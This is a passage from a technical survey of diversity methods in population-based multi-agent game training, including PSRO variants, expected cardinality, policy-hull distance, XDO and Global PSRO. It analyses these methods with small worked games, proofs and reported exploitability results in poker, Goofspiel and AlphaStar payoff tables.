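The method is meant to build on each strategy's strengths and ignore its weaknesses. In the disc game, training rock against scissors, which rock beats, moves rock outwards. Training rock against paper would make it more like scissors and shrink the triangle. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method could fill a population with narrow specialists if every strategy has its own weakness.

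The method can also stop before it reaches an equilibrium. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, credited to earlier work by McAleer and others, in which rock paper scissors has a fourth strategy, X, that beats each of the other three by 0.4. Starting from rock, paper or scissors alone, the rectified method finds the other two. Rock then trains against scissors and itself. Against these two, X would earn 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, but rock already earns 1 + 0 = 1, so training produces nothing new. The same happens to paper and scissors, and the method stops with a population exploitability of 0.4. Double oracle would add X in the next round, because it trains against all three together. In the five-strategy game, Strong wins by 0.5, so it would tie with rock's total of 1, which makes that game a borderline case.

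The example depends on the method selecting opponents. The pseudocode from Balduzzi and colleagues instead keeps all of them and counts the new strategy's losses as zero. Under that version, X scores 1.2 in total and rock scores 1, so the method finds X. If X won by only 0.3, both versions would stop without finding it.

Experience with StarCraft II also suggests that weaknesses should not be ignored. Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's developers found overcoming weaknesses more important than amplifying strengths.

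### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a score that covers the whole population, including strategies that the equilibrium never plays. They use the determinantal point process, a tool from physics that draws random subsets and favours dissimilar items. Let $M$ be the payoff matrix and $L = MM^{\top}$. The entry $L_{ij}$ is the dot product of the payoff rows of strategies $i$ and $j$, so it is large if the two do well and badly against the same opponents. The process draws a subset $Y$ with probability proportional to the determinant of the submatrix of $L$ whose rows and columns correspond to the strategies in $Y$. This determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the payoff rows of those strategies. Two identical rows span no area, so the process never draws both.

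Expected cardinality is the average size of the subset drawn. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}|Y| = \mathrm{Tr}\big(I - (L+I)^{-1}\big) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}.$$

For rock, paper and scissors, $L$ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The empty subset has weight 1, each single strategy has weight 2, and each pair has weight $2 \times 2 - (-1)(-1) = 3$. All three together have weight 0 because the rows add up to zero, so the box is flat. The weights total 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, so the average subset size is (6 × 1 + 9 × 2)/16 = 1.5.

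Perez Nieves and colleagues considered simpler scores. The determinant of the whole matrix is zero as soon as one strategy is redundant. The rank of the matrix excludes exact copies but counts near-copies in full, so a player who chooses rock 99% of the time would add a new dimension next to one who chooses it 98% of the time. Expected cardinality rises only slightly for near-copies and can't exceed the rank.

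The score still depends on details that don't affect play. By the formula, adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors raises the score from 1.5 to 1.67. If a win were worth 0.1 instead of 1, the score for the original three would be 0.06.

The training algorithm is PSRO with an extra term. Where PSRO looks for the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's current mixture $\sigma$, the new version solves

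$$\max_{\pi}\; u(\pi, \sigma) + \tau\, D\big(\Pi \cup \{\pi\}\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the population, $D$ is its expected cardinality and $\tau$ sets how much diversity counts. The main theoretical argument that Perez Nieves and colleagues offer for the extra term is that it enlarges the gamescape.

### Distance from the gamescape and the unified measure

One can also reward that enlargement directly. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, give a new strategy with payoff row $a$ a bonus equal to its squared distance from the nearest point of the gamescape:

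$$\min_{\beta \ge 0,\; \sum_j \beta_j = 1} \big\|M^{\top}\beta - a\big\|^2.$$

The bonus is the new policy's distance from the gamescape, which is zero if a mixture of existing strategies could already produce the same results. This distance has no explicit formula, so the algorithm maximizes a lower bound that does. It picks an opponent according to how strongly the payoff against that opponent affects the bound, then trains the new policy to do better or worse against it, whichever increases the bound. Liu, Jia and colleagues warn that maximizing the bound from a bad starting point can push a policy towards worse payoffs, so they first train for payoff and a bonus based on behaviour, and only then for distance from the gamescape.

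Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula that covers several of these scores. Describe each strategy $i$ by a list of numbers $\phi_i$, such as its payoff row, and choose a function $K$ that measures how similar two descriptions are. The unified diversity measure is

$$\sum_i f(\lambda_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $K(\phi_i, \phi_j)$ and $f$ is an increasing function. Expected cardinality is the case where $K$ is the ordinary product of two rows and $f(x) = x/(1+x)$. Effective diversity fits less exactly. To include it, Liu, Yu and colleagues treat maximizing a sum of absolute values as equivalent to maximizing a sum of squares, and the two can favour different populations.

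Their algorithm uses $K(x,y) = (\langle x,y\rangle + 1)^3$, where $\langle x,y\rangle$ is the dot product of two rows, and $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x}) - 1/2$. This $f$ levels off quickly, so stretching the gamescape further in a direction it already covers raises the measure only a little, while adding a new direction raises it more. They add the measure to the PSRO objective as a bonus, as Perez Nieves and colleagues do with expected cardinality.

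### Strong and Weak

The five-strategy game shows how these scores relate to exploitability. Start with rock, paper and scissors, then add either Strong, which beats all three, or Weak, which loses to all three:

| Population | Population exploitability | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Unified measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| With Strong | 0 | 0 | 2.36 | 1.99 |
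| With Weak | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.36 | 1.99 |

Strong completes the population and Weak is useless, but adding either one raises expected cardinality and the unified measure by the same amount. Both are also equally far from the gamescape. Against rock, paper and scissors, Strong's row is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and Weak's is (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so one lies directly above the centre of the triangle and the other directly below, both at a squared distance of 0.75. These scores depend only on the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, and a row of losses is as long as a row of equally large wins.

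Adding Weak correctly leaves effective diversity unchanged, but adding Strong reduces it to 0, because the equilibrium then consists of Strong alone. A population that contains only rock also has an effective diversity of 0, and its population exploitability is 1. The most exploitable population in this game therefore gets the same score as one that solves the game.

### A larger gamescape can be no better

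Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. They do so with two small games.

In one game, the opponent can play only rock, paper or scissors, while player 1 also has an improved version of each. An improved move beats its plain namesake and otherwise gets the same results. Player 1's population is scissors, improved rock and improved paper. The opponent's population is rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. Population exploitability works out at 0.4, and player 1 can add one of two strategies:

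- Improved scissors gets the same results as plain scissors against everything in the opponent's population, since that population doesn't contain scissors. The gamescape stays the same, but population exploitability falls to 1/3.
- An even mixture of rock and improved rock earns 0.5 against rock and −1 against paper, which no mixture of player 1's strategies could produce. The gamescape grows. But improved rock, which player 1 already has, does at least as well against every move, so population exploitability stays at 0.4.

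The other game gives both players the same five strategies. The table lists each pairing once, with the payoff of the row strategy:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | | | |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | | |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| E | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

Both populations consist of A and B. Population exploitability is 4, because E beats both of them by 4. Suppose player 1 can add C or D. D beats A and B, which no mixture of the two could do, so it enlarges the gamescape. But D also loses to E by 4, so population exploitability stays at 4. C gets the same results against A and B as an even mixture of A and B, so the gamescape doesn't change. But C beats E, and adding it cuts population exploitability to 2.17.

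Both examples work because the gamescape records results only against opponents already in the population, while population exploitability depends on all the opponents the rules allow. C is valuable only because of a match against a strategy that neither player has found.

Adding a strategy never raises population exploitability, so the theorem doesn't imply that aiming for a larger gamescape makes a population worse. But doing so uses a round of training that could have produced something more useful.

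### Diversity as a bonus

Expected cardinality, the distance from the gamescape and the unified measure all serve as bonuses added to the payoff against the current opponents, so nobody maximizes them alone. This answers the objection about Strong and Weak. Strong earns 0.5 against the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, while Weak earns −0.5. Their diversity bonuses are equal, so Strong has the higher total whatever the weight $\tau$.

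The defence works less well if the search fails to find Strong, which is a real possibility with reinforcement learning. Suppose the best candidates it finds are Weak and another copy of rock. With expected cardinality as the bonus, Weak has the higher total when $\tau$ exceeds about 0.72, so the algorithm adds Weak, which loses to everything in the population. Yao and colleagues suspect that Liu, Jia and colleagues switch on the gamescape bonus late in training because it can reward losing in this way.

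The reply also doesn't fully deal with the game with strategies A to E. If both players have A and B, the restricted equilibrium is B. Against B, E earns 4, D earns 1 and C earns −0.5. Their squared distances from the gamescape are 25, 1 and 0. Both parts of the objective therefore rank E first and C last, whatever the weight. Adding E to player 1's population lowers population exploitability from 4 to 2.94, while C would have lowered it to 2.17. The setback is brief, because once both players have E, the best response to E is C, which the loop adds in the next round. Plain double oracle, which has no bonus, would take the same two steps.

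This defence doesn't apply to the rectified Nash response, because that response changes the opponents or payoffs a new strategy trains on instead of adding a bonus to an ordinary best response.

A bonus also weakens the argument that double oracle ends at an equilibrium, because that requires exact best responses and the strategy with the highest combined score may not be one. Perez Nieves and colleagues prove convergence for a version of fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past play, provided $\tau$ shrinks to zero. Yao and colleagues point out that the earlier papers on diversity leave it unclear whether their PSRO variants have found an equilibrium when they stop improving.

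### Exploitability in the experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues compared populations by playing them against each other in pairs, with each side mixing its own members optimally. The games were Blotto with 10 coins and 3 areas and a related game with continuous choices. The rectified method beat self-play, PSRO and a version of PSRO that trains against all past strategies equally, across a wide range of amounts of computation. They did not report exploitability. Their comparison shows which of two populations wins, but a third could still beat both.

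Later tests were less favourable to the rectified method. In Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids, Yao and colleagues had the final programs play each other, and plain PSRO beat the rectified version 61% of the time.

Both papers with a first author named Liu include the non-transitive mixture game, and they give exact numbers for most of these methods. Each player picks a point on a plane with seven hills, and the heights of the hills at that point determine how much weight the player puts on each. Each hill beats three others and loses to the other three, and a player also gains from having more total weight. A good population must therefore cover all seven hills while staying close to their peaks. The table gives exploitability summed over the two players and multiplied by 100. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

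| Method | Liu, Jia and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 54.66 ± 0.06 | 33.71 ± 0.37 |
| Rectified Nash response | 54.90 ± 0.10 | 35.11 ± 0.23 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 13.21 ± 0.29 | 2.34 ± 0.43 |
| Expected cardinality | 13.24 ± 0.33 | 2.05 ± 0.38 |
| Pipeline PSRO with gamescape distance | 13.77 ± 0.40 | – |
| Unified measure | – | 2.07 ± 0.37 |

Pipeline PSRO, which trains several new policies in parallel without a diversity bonus, achieves nearly all of the improvement over PSRO. The methods with a bonus do about as well, with differences within the stated errors. These results give little evidence that a bonus based on payoffs lowers exploitability in this game beyond what parallel training achieves.

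Liu, Jia and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong measure because it evaluates only one mixture from each population. They prefer population effectivity, the payoff that a population's best mixture can guarantee. This is a one-player version of population exploitability with the sign reversed. Against the strongest opponents they tried, adding the gamescape bonus to Pipeline PSRO improved population effectivity from −12.51 to −12.42 (again multiplied by 100), compared with −54.59 for plain PSRO.

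In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the unified measure had a clearer lead at the same setting, scoring 1.81 against 1.12 for Pipeline PSRO. But true population effectivity can't be positive in this game, because both players have the same options and an opponent could always copy the population's mixture and tie. The reported figures are positive because the search for opponents, which itself used PSRO, missed the strongest ones, so the figures measure performance only against the opponents it found.

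Results on a payoff table of 888 policies from AlphaStar's training are more encouraging. Perez Nieves and colleagues report that their method reached the lowest exploitability with fewer than 50 policies, while self-play, PSRO, Pipeline PSRO and the rectified method levelled off at higher values. Across this table and 27 others like it, they report exploitability near zero in almost all cases and never higher than with the other methods. Liu, Jia and colleagues report the lowest exploitability on the AlphaStar table for their own method, as do Liu, Yu and colleagues for theirs. In Blotto, the unified measure did about as well as the other diversity bonuses and better than the methods without one. Liu, Jia and colleagues say they tuned the weights of their bonuses extensively, which may account for some of their lead.

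In the AlphaStar test, a strategy is a mixture of the 888 policies, and its exploitability is the most that any one of those policies could gain against it. The test therefore shows how efficiently an algorithm finds a good mixture from a fixed list of policies. It doesn't involve searching for new ways to play StarCraft II, and the results would be the same even if some other player could beat all 888 policies.

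## Diversity measured by behaviour

Two policies can get the same results against every opponent in a population and still play differently, and the difference may matter against an opponent the population lacks. In the game with strategies A to E, C looked like a mixture of A and B until it met E. Behavioural measures compare policies' actions, so they would have counted C as new from the start. They also count differences that never affect a result, such as the StarCraft II unit's movement in a circle.

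### Situations and actions visited

Liu, Jia and colleagues paired their gamescape bonus with one based on the occupancy measure, which describes how often a pair of policies reaches each situation and what the players do there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the pair of policies, $s$ a situation, $a$ the players' actions, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that gives later moves less weight. A new policy plays against the opponent's side of the restricted equilibrium, and its bonus is the divergence between the resulting occupancy measure and that of the restricted equilibrium itself. In a game with a single decision, such as rock paper scissors, the bonus depends only on the action probabilities.

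Nobody can compute this divergence exactly in a large game, so Liu, Jia and colleagues use a substitute. They take a neural network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on situations and actions from the restricted equilibrium. The second network makes larger errors on play that differs from its training data, and the new policy receives the size of the error as an extra reward.

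Yao and colleagues point out that this bonus compares a new policy only with the equilibrium mixture, not with the rest of the population. If the population is rock, paper and scissors, the mixture is a third of each. A second copy of rock is quite far from that mixture, so it earns a bonus even though the population already contains rock.

In the non-transitive mixture game, adding only this bonus to Pipeline PSRO raised exploitability from 13.21 to 41.13 (summed over the players and multiplied by 100). Adding it together with the gamescape bonus gave 13.26. When Liu, Jia and colleagues varied the weight of one bonus at a time, exploitability never fell below 14, and the largest weights at least doubled it.

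The combination looked better in Google Research Football, a simulated football game with eleven players a side. A program trained with both bonuses won 78% of its games against plain PSRO, 69% against a program with only the behavioural bonus and 57% against one with only the gamescape bonus. The game is too large to compute exploitability exactly, so these figures only measure performance against the opponents tested.

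### The distance to the policy hull

Yao and colleagues' method, policy space diversity PSRO (PSD-PSRO), rewards a new policy for its distance from the nearest mixture in the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the population's existing policies. A policy that the population can already reproduce by mixing, such as a second copy of rock, gets no bonus.

The reason for enlarging the hull is that, as mentioned earlier, this can never raise population exploitability. The proof is short. Write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two players' hulls. Population exploitability is then

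$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\min_{\sigma_2 \in H_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\sigma_2) \;+\; \min_{\sigma_1 \in H_1}\max_{\pi_2} u_2(\sigma_1,\pi_2)\Big].$$

Each minimum is reached by the mixture that loses least to a best response from the full game. If a hull grows, every old mixture is still available, so the minimum cannot rise. This holds for any new policy and any opponents in the population, but a larger gamescape does not guarantee it.

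Measuring distance requires writing each policy as a list of numbers. Yao and colleagues say this representation should be one-to-one, so that different policies have different lists. Payoff rows don't meet this requirement. The representation should also be linear, meaning that the list for a mixture is the weighted average of its members' lists. Otherwise the averages of the lists would not correspond to the policy hull, and a policy could look new when it was only a mixture of old ones.

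In a game with several decisions, the action probabilities of a mixture of strategies are not always the average of those strategies' probabilities. Suppose one poker player always bets and always calls a raise, while another bets 25% of the time and always folds to a raise. An even mixture of the two bets 62.5% of the time. It calls a raise 80% of the time, rather than the 50% given by averaging their responses, because the player who always calls also bets more often and so faces more raises.

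The sequence form fixes this. For every situation and action, it multiplies together the player's own action probabilities along the path that leads there, including the last action. For the two poker players and their mixture it gives:

| | Check | Bet | Bet, then call | Bet, then fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second player | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Even mixture | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

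The last row is the average of the two above it, and dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives the 80%. The sequence form leaves out the opponent's choices and the deal of the cards, so it describes the policy alone. It can't distinguish two policies that differ only in situations that their own earlier actions rule out, but these policies get the same results against every opponent.

### From distance to training objective

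Yao and colleagues compare two policies in a single situation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is zero if the two policies choose each action with the same probability, and large if the first often takes actions that the second rarely takes. The distance between whole policies is a weighted sum of these divergences, with more weight on situations that the new policy reaches more often.

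The formula leaves part of the weighting open. Yao and colleagues multiply by the probability that some opponent $b$ plays the moves that lead to the situation, which turns the sum into an average they can estimate from games:

$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi,\, b}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

One plays the new policy $\pi$ against $b$, computes the divergence from $\pi'$ in each situation that comes up, and averages. The new policy then solves

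$$\max_{\pi}\; u(\pi,\sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in H} \mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's side of the restricted equilibrium, $H$ is the player's own policy hull, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance counts. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary PSRO. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Copy the newest policy in the population as a starting point, and sample some mixtures from the policy hull.
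2. Play the new policy against opponents drawn from the restricted equilibrium.
3. Reward it for the result of each game and, with weight $\lambda$, for its divergence from the nearest sampled mixture.
4. After a fixed number of games, add the policy to the population, fill in the payoff matrix and solve for the new restricted equilibrium.

In Leduc poker, computing the diversity term took 7.9% of the running time.

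### The convergence proof

Yao and colleagues prove that if every step is exact and the method can no longer enlarge the hull, it has found an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose population exploitability is still above zero. Then at least one player has a best response that earns more than their strategy in the restricted equilibrium. No policy in that player's hull earns more than that strategy, and every policy in the hull has a distance of zero. The best response has a distance of at least zero, so its total of payoff and distance is higher than that of any policy in the hull. The policy with the highest total must therefore lie outside the hull, and adding it enlarges the hull.

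The proof requires only that the bonus is never negative and is zero inside the hull. A bonus of zero everywhere meets both conditions, so plain PSRO has the same guarantee. The exact distance from the gamescape also meets them, since the results of a mixture always lie in the gamescape. The behavioural bonus from Liu, Jia and colleagues fails the second condition, as the copy of rock shows, and so does expected cardinality, which rises when the population gains a second copy of scissors. The theorem shows that PSD-PSRO's bonus does not harm convergence in the exact case, but it gives no reason to expect faster progress than without a bonus.

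Yao and colleagues also state that each exact step reduces population exploitability, which is too strong if they mean a strict reduction. In the five-strategy game, suppose both players have rock and paper, so the restricted equilibrium is paper. Scissors, Strong and Weak are equally far from the hull, and scissors earns the most against paper, so it has the highest total for any $\lambda$. Adding scissors leaves population exploitability at 0.5.

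The practical version also departs from the proof in two ways, apart from the usual problem that reinforcement learning may miss the best policy. First, the derivation assumes that $b$ plays every action with nonzero probability, so that behaviour in every situation counts. In the experiments, $b$ is the opponent's restricted equilibrium, which may never lead to some situations, and a policy earns nothing for behaving differently in those. An opponent from outside the population could well lead to them.

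The other departure is to sample mixtures instead of searching the whole hull. The nearest mixture in a sample can't be closer than the nearest in the hull, so sampling can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. If the sample from the hull of rock, paper and scissors contained only the even mixture, a copy of rock would get a distance of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, when the true distance is zero. Yao and colleagues report satisfactory results with sampling but give no bound on the error.

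### Equal distance, unequal value

Even an exact distance doesn't determine how much a new policy helps. If we write each policy as its probabilities of playing rock, paper, scissors, Strong and Weak, then Strong is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and Weak is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The nearest mixture of rock, paper and scissors is a third of each for both policies, at a squared distance of 4/3. The KL divergence is infinite for both, because the population never plays either. If every strategy makes its intended move 96% of the time and each of the other four 1% of the time, as a trained program might, the divergence is 4.28 for both.

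But only Strong lowers population exploitability. As with the payoff-based bonuses, the payoff term ranks Strong above Weak if training finds both. If training finds only Weak and another copy of rock, Weak has a higher total than the copy once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11.

The game with strategies A to E shows the same limitation. C and D are equally far from the hull of A and B, so the new bonus is the same for both, whereas the gamescape bonus was higher for D. But D still earns more against the restricted equilibrium, so the full objective ranks it above C, even though only C lowers population exploitability.

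In a large game there are many ways to play badly, and most of them are probably far from any strategy in a trained population. So the size of $\lambda$ relative to the payoffs matters a great deal.

### Results for PSD-PSRO

Yao and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in two games. In the non-transitive mixture game, exploitability multiplied by 100 was 40.88 without the bonus, 1.72 at the best weight and 8.22 at the largest. In Leduc poker, where they measured exploitability exactly, the results were:

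| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

The best weight reduces exploitability by 40%, and the largest raises it above its level with no bonus. Weights from 0.1 to 2 all reduce it, so the method doesn't need very precise tuning in this game. Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing the weight for a new game.

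They also found that, on the AlphaStar table, PSD-PSRO's populations ended with lower exploitability and lower population exploitability than those of PSRO, Pipeline PSRO, the rectified Nash response, expected cardinality and the combined bonuses from Liu, Jia and colleagues. Here the distance is the divergence between two probability distributions over the table's 888 programs. Those programs are again the only opponents that count towards exploitability.

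In Leduc poker, PSD-PSRO again did best on both measures, but it was compared only with PSRO, Pipeline PSRO and the rectified method. Yao and colleagues left out expected cardinality because it does not scale to reinforcement learning, and the combined bonuses because no code was available for complex games. The comparison therefore doesn't test behavioural diversity against payoff diversity in poker.

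In Goofspiel, where the higher of two secretly bid cards wins each prize, a player can easily beat any deterministic strategy by bidding one rank higher each time and giving up the prize on which the opponent bids a king. With five cards per player, Yao and colleagues could compute exact exploitability, and PSD-PSRO reduced it more than the other methods did. With eight cards they could not, so they had the final programs play each other. PSD-PSRO won 57.8% against PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO and 64.2% against the rectified method.

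### Training without a payoff matrix

Behavioural measures have a practical advantage, because one can compute them without playing every policy against every other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, prefer them partly for this reason. If each of $N$ players has $M$ policies and each entry of the payoff matrix takes $K$ games, the latest round of PSRO needs

$$\big(M^N - (M-1)^N\big)K$$

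games to fill the new entries. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, that is about 3.4 million games, while training a best response takes around 10,000. With two players it is only 19,000, so the saving depends heavily on the number of players. In the Leduc runs of Yao and colleagues, the payoff matrix took 31% of the time and best responses took 60%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also argue that behavioural diversity enlarges the policy hull and so reduces population exploitability, while payoff diversity may not. The monotonicity result supports only the weaker claim that population exploitability does not rise.

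Their own method keeps a window of limited size, about 30 policies in their games, instead of a growing population. The method records each new policy's results while it trains against the others and uses them as a payoff matrix, which is only approximate because the policy changes during training. When the window is full, the method sorts the policies into Nash clusters and drops the one with the smallest weight in the last cluster.

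Dropping policies removes the monotonicity guarantee, because the hull can shrink. In the five-strategy game, a population of rock and paper has paper in its first Nash cluster and rock in its last. Removing rock raises population exploitability from 0.5 to 1, since rock was the only protection against scissors.

The experiments suggest that the risk can be worth taking. In Leduc poker, the window combined with the PSD-PSRO bonus was slightly less exploitable than PSD-PSRO, and plain PSRO took 2.58 times as long. In Goofspiel, plain PSRO took 1.81 times as long with two players and 6.23 times as long with three. The window method was also less exploitable than the other methods tested in the two-player version. For three players, Liu, Liu and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating based on match results, because calculating exploitability took too much computation.

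In two-player Goofspiel, the best version of Liu, Liu and colleagues' method left out the diversity bonus, which they report had no positive effect there. It used a technique from McAleer and colleagues' Anytime PSRO that adjusts the population's mixture to be hard to exploit while the best response is still learning. That technique didn't help the method in Leduc poker. Liu, Liu and colleagues chose the components separately for each game, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

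### Selecting policies by population exploitability

If the aim is low population exploitability, one can also try to estimate it directly for each possible addition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, do this in two phases:

1. Choose several mixtures of the current population, one of them by a standard rule such as the restricted equilibrium and the rest at random. Train a response to each, using one neural network that takes the mixture as an input.
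2. For each response, imagine adding it to the population. Adjust the weights of the enlarged population to make it hard to exploit, while a second network, the evaluator, learns to exploit it. Add the response that leads to the lowest estimated population exploitability, together with the evaluator's response to that population.

A correction to the score penalizes a candidate that has little weight in the adjusted mixture, because its low estimate may be an error. With exact responses and estimates, the method would choose Strong for a population of rock, paper and scissors. Weak would never be a candidate, because it is not a best response to any mixture.

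Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on Goofspiel with 13 cards per player. They gave every method the same number of game steps, including those Global PSRO used to choose between candidates. After 153.6 million steps, Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability was 0.046 ± 0.016 over four runs. The table shows PSRO with and without the PSD-PSRO bonus, for four ways of choosing training opponents. Projected replicator dynamics and AlphaRank are rules based on evolutionary models.

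| Choice of opponents | PSRO | PSRO with distance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted equilibrium | 0.193 ± 0.044 | 0.211 ± 0.028 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 ± 0.013 | 0.309 ± 0.001 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 ± 0.054 | 0.160 ± 0.006 |
| All policies equally | 0.230 ± 0.001 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |

The bonus clearly helped in two of the four cases and made little difference in the others. Early in training, after 19.2 million steps, it gave worse results in all four. Overall, the effect was much weaker than in Leduc poker, although Yao and colleagues tuned the bonus's weight there and a different weight might have done better here.

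These numbers are estimates from trained opponents, because exact best responses take too much computation at this size. The methods only add policies, so by the monotonicity result true population exploitability can't rise during training, which gives a rough check on the estimates. Yet the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, and the estimate for PSRO against all policies equally rose from 0.200 to 0.254 later in training. We should therefore expect errors of 0.03 to 0.05, which is more than the effect of the bonus in two rows of the table. Global PSRO's lead over every method in the table is larger than these errors.

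In smaller games, Zhang and colleagues computed population exploitability exactly. Global PSRO had the lowest values in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, while plain PSRO was slightly better in Kuhn poker. Performance fell most when candidates were chosen at random or only one was generated, so most of the gain seems to come from the selection step. Adding a diversity bonus when generating candidates helped further in Leduc poker, but the gains elsewhere were small or inconsistent. Diversity may be more useful for producing candidates than for choosing between them.

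Selection by population exploitability still depends on what the evaluator finds. If the candidates don't include Strong and the evaluator doesn't find it, the estimate misses the discovery gap of rock, paper and scissors, and every further candidate looks equally unnecessary.

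## What a population guarantees against strategies outside it

It follows from the definition of a restricted equilibrium that some opponents can't hurt a program even if it has never met them. Let $\sigma_1$ be player 1's side of the restricted equilibrium and $v_\Pi$ what player 1 earns in it. No member of the opponent's population can push player 1 below $v_\Pi$, since the opponent would otherwise gain by switching to that member. A payoff against a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs against its members $\pi_2^j$, so mixtures can't do it either:

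$$u_1\Big(\sigma_1, \sum_j \beta_j \pi_2^j\Big) = \sum_j \beta_j\, u_1(\sigma_1, \pi_2^j) \;\ge\; v_\Pi.$$

The guarantee covers every opponent in the policy hull, including some who look new. The poker player who bets 62.5% of the time and calls 80% of raises, for example, plays exactly like an even mixture of two simpler players, so a population containing those two covers that player too. The guarantee also holds against an opponent who switches between members of the population from game to game, even in reaction to earlier results, as long as the program secretly makes a new draw from its own mixture each time.

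$v_\Pi$ is the value of the restricted game, which can be far from the value of the full game. If player 1 can choose rock, paper or scissors and the opponent's population contains only rock, player 1 plays paper in the restricted equilibrium and $v_\Pi$ is 1. In the full game, no strategy can guarantee more than 0. When both players have the same options and share one population, $v_\Pi$ is 0, so the program at least ties on average with everything in the hull.

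In practice the payoffs are estimates. If every entry of the matrix is within $\delta$ of its true value, the program secures at least the estimated value minus $\delta$. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard error of an entry is at most 0.018 after 3,000 games, the number that McAleer and colleagues play for each pair of policies in Goofspiel. The largest error in a big matrix will usually be several times that, but playing more games can make it arbitrarily small.

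### Switching in mid-game

A mixture picks one member and keeps it for the whole game, so an opponent who plays like one member for a while and then like another is usually outside the hull. Such an opponent can cause large losses using only moves that members of the population make.

Suppose two players play rock paper scissors twice, see the result of the first round before the second, and add up the two payoffs. The population consists of three strategies: always rock, always paper and always scissors. Its restricted equilibrium is the even mixture, which ties on average with all three. But whichever strategy is drawn from the mixture repeats its first move, so an opponent can play rock in the first round, see that move, and beat it in the second. This opponent ties on average in the first round and always wins the second, so the exploitability is 1. No other mixture of the three is less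 exploitable, because the first round always reveals which strategy was drawn.

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by letting the program mix at every decision. Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) keeps the double oracle loop but builds a larger restricted game, which allows every action that at least one member of the population would take in a given situation. In the two-round example, the three members together use every move in every situation, so the restricted game is already the full game. At its equilibrium, players pick a new random move in each round, and their exploitability is 0. With the same population, ordinary double oracle would consider only three deterministic strategies, while XDO considers all 81 that differ in behaviour.

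XDO's equilibrium therefore guarantees its value against any opponent who takes only actions that some member would take in the same situation, including opponents who switch between members mid-game. For games with too many actions to list, a neural version has each player choose before every move which member will make it. The same guarantee applies if the solver finds the equilibrium of this switching game, but McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that current deep learning methods don't ensure this.

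The wider restricted game can also save many rounds. McAleer and colleagues consider games in which chance picks one of $k$ tables, both players see which, and both then choose one of $n$ actions. Player 1 wants the choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. XDO finishes in $2n$ rounds, however many tables there are, while the best known upper limit for double oracle is $2n^k$. With ten tables and three actions, that is 6 rounds for XDO and a limit of 118,098 for double oracle, although nobody has shown that double oracle needs close to that many. For a slightly altered version of these games, McAleer and colleagues prove only that it can need at least $k(n-1)+1$ rounds, which is 21 for the same numbers of tables and actions. In Leduc poker, with exact best responses, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150.

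But each round of XDO takes more work because the restricted game is larger. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that XDO repeatedly halves its accuracy target, and that each halving roughly quadruples the number of steps the solver needs. In the worst case, the number of samples XDO needs grows exponentially with the number of situations in the game, though the number of rounds grows only linearly. In a sequential version of Blotto, XDO had visited over a million situations and was still much more exploitable than a variant that computes best responses at fixed intervals.

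XDO also gives no guarantee against an action that no member of the population would take. Such an action leads to situations outside the restricted game, where the equilibrium doesn't specify what to do and the algorithm fills in arbitrary actions.

### The discovery gap

The exploitability of a pair of mixtures can be split according to whether the population contains the responses that exploit them. Write $\Pi_i$ for player $i$'s population. Then

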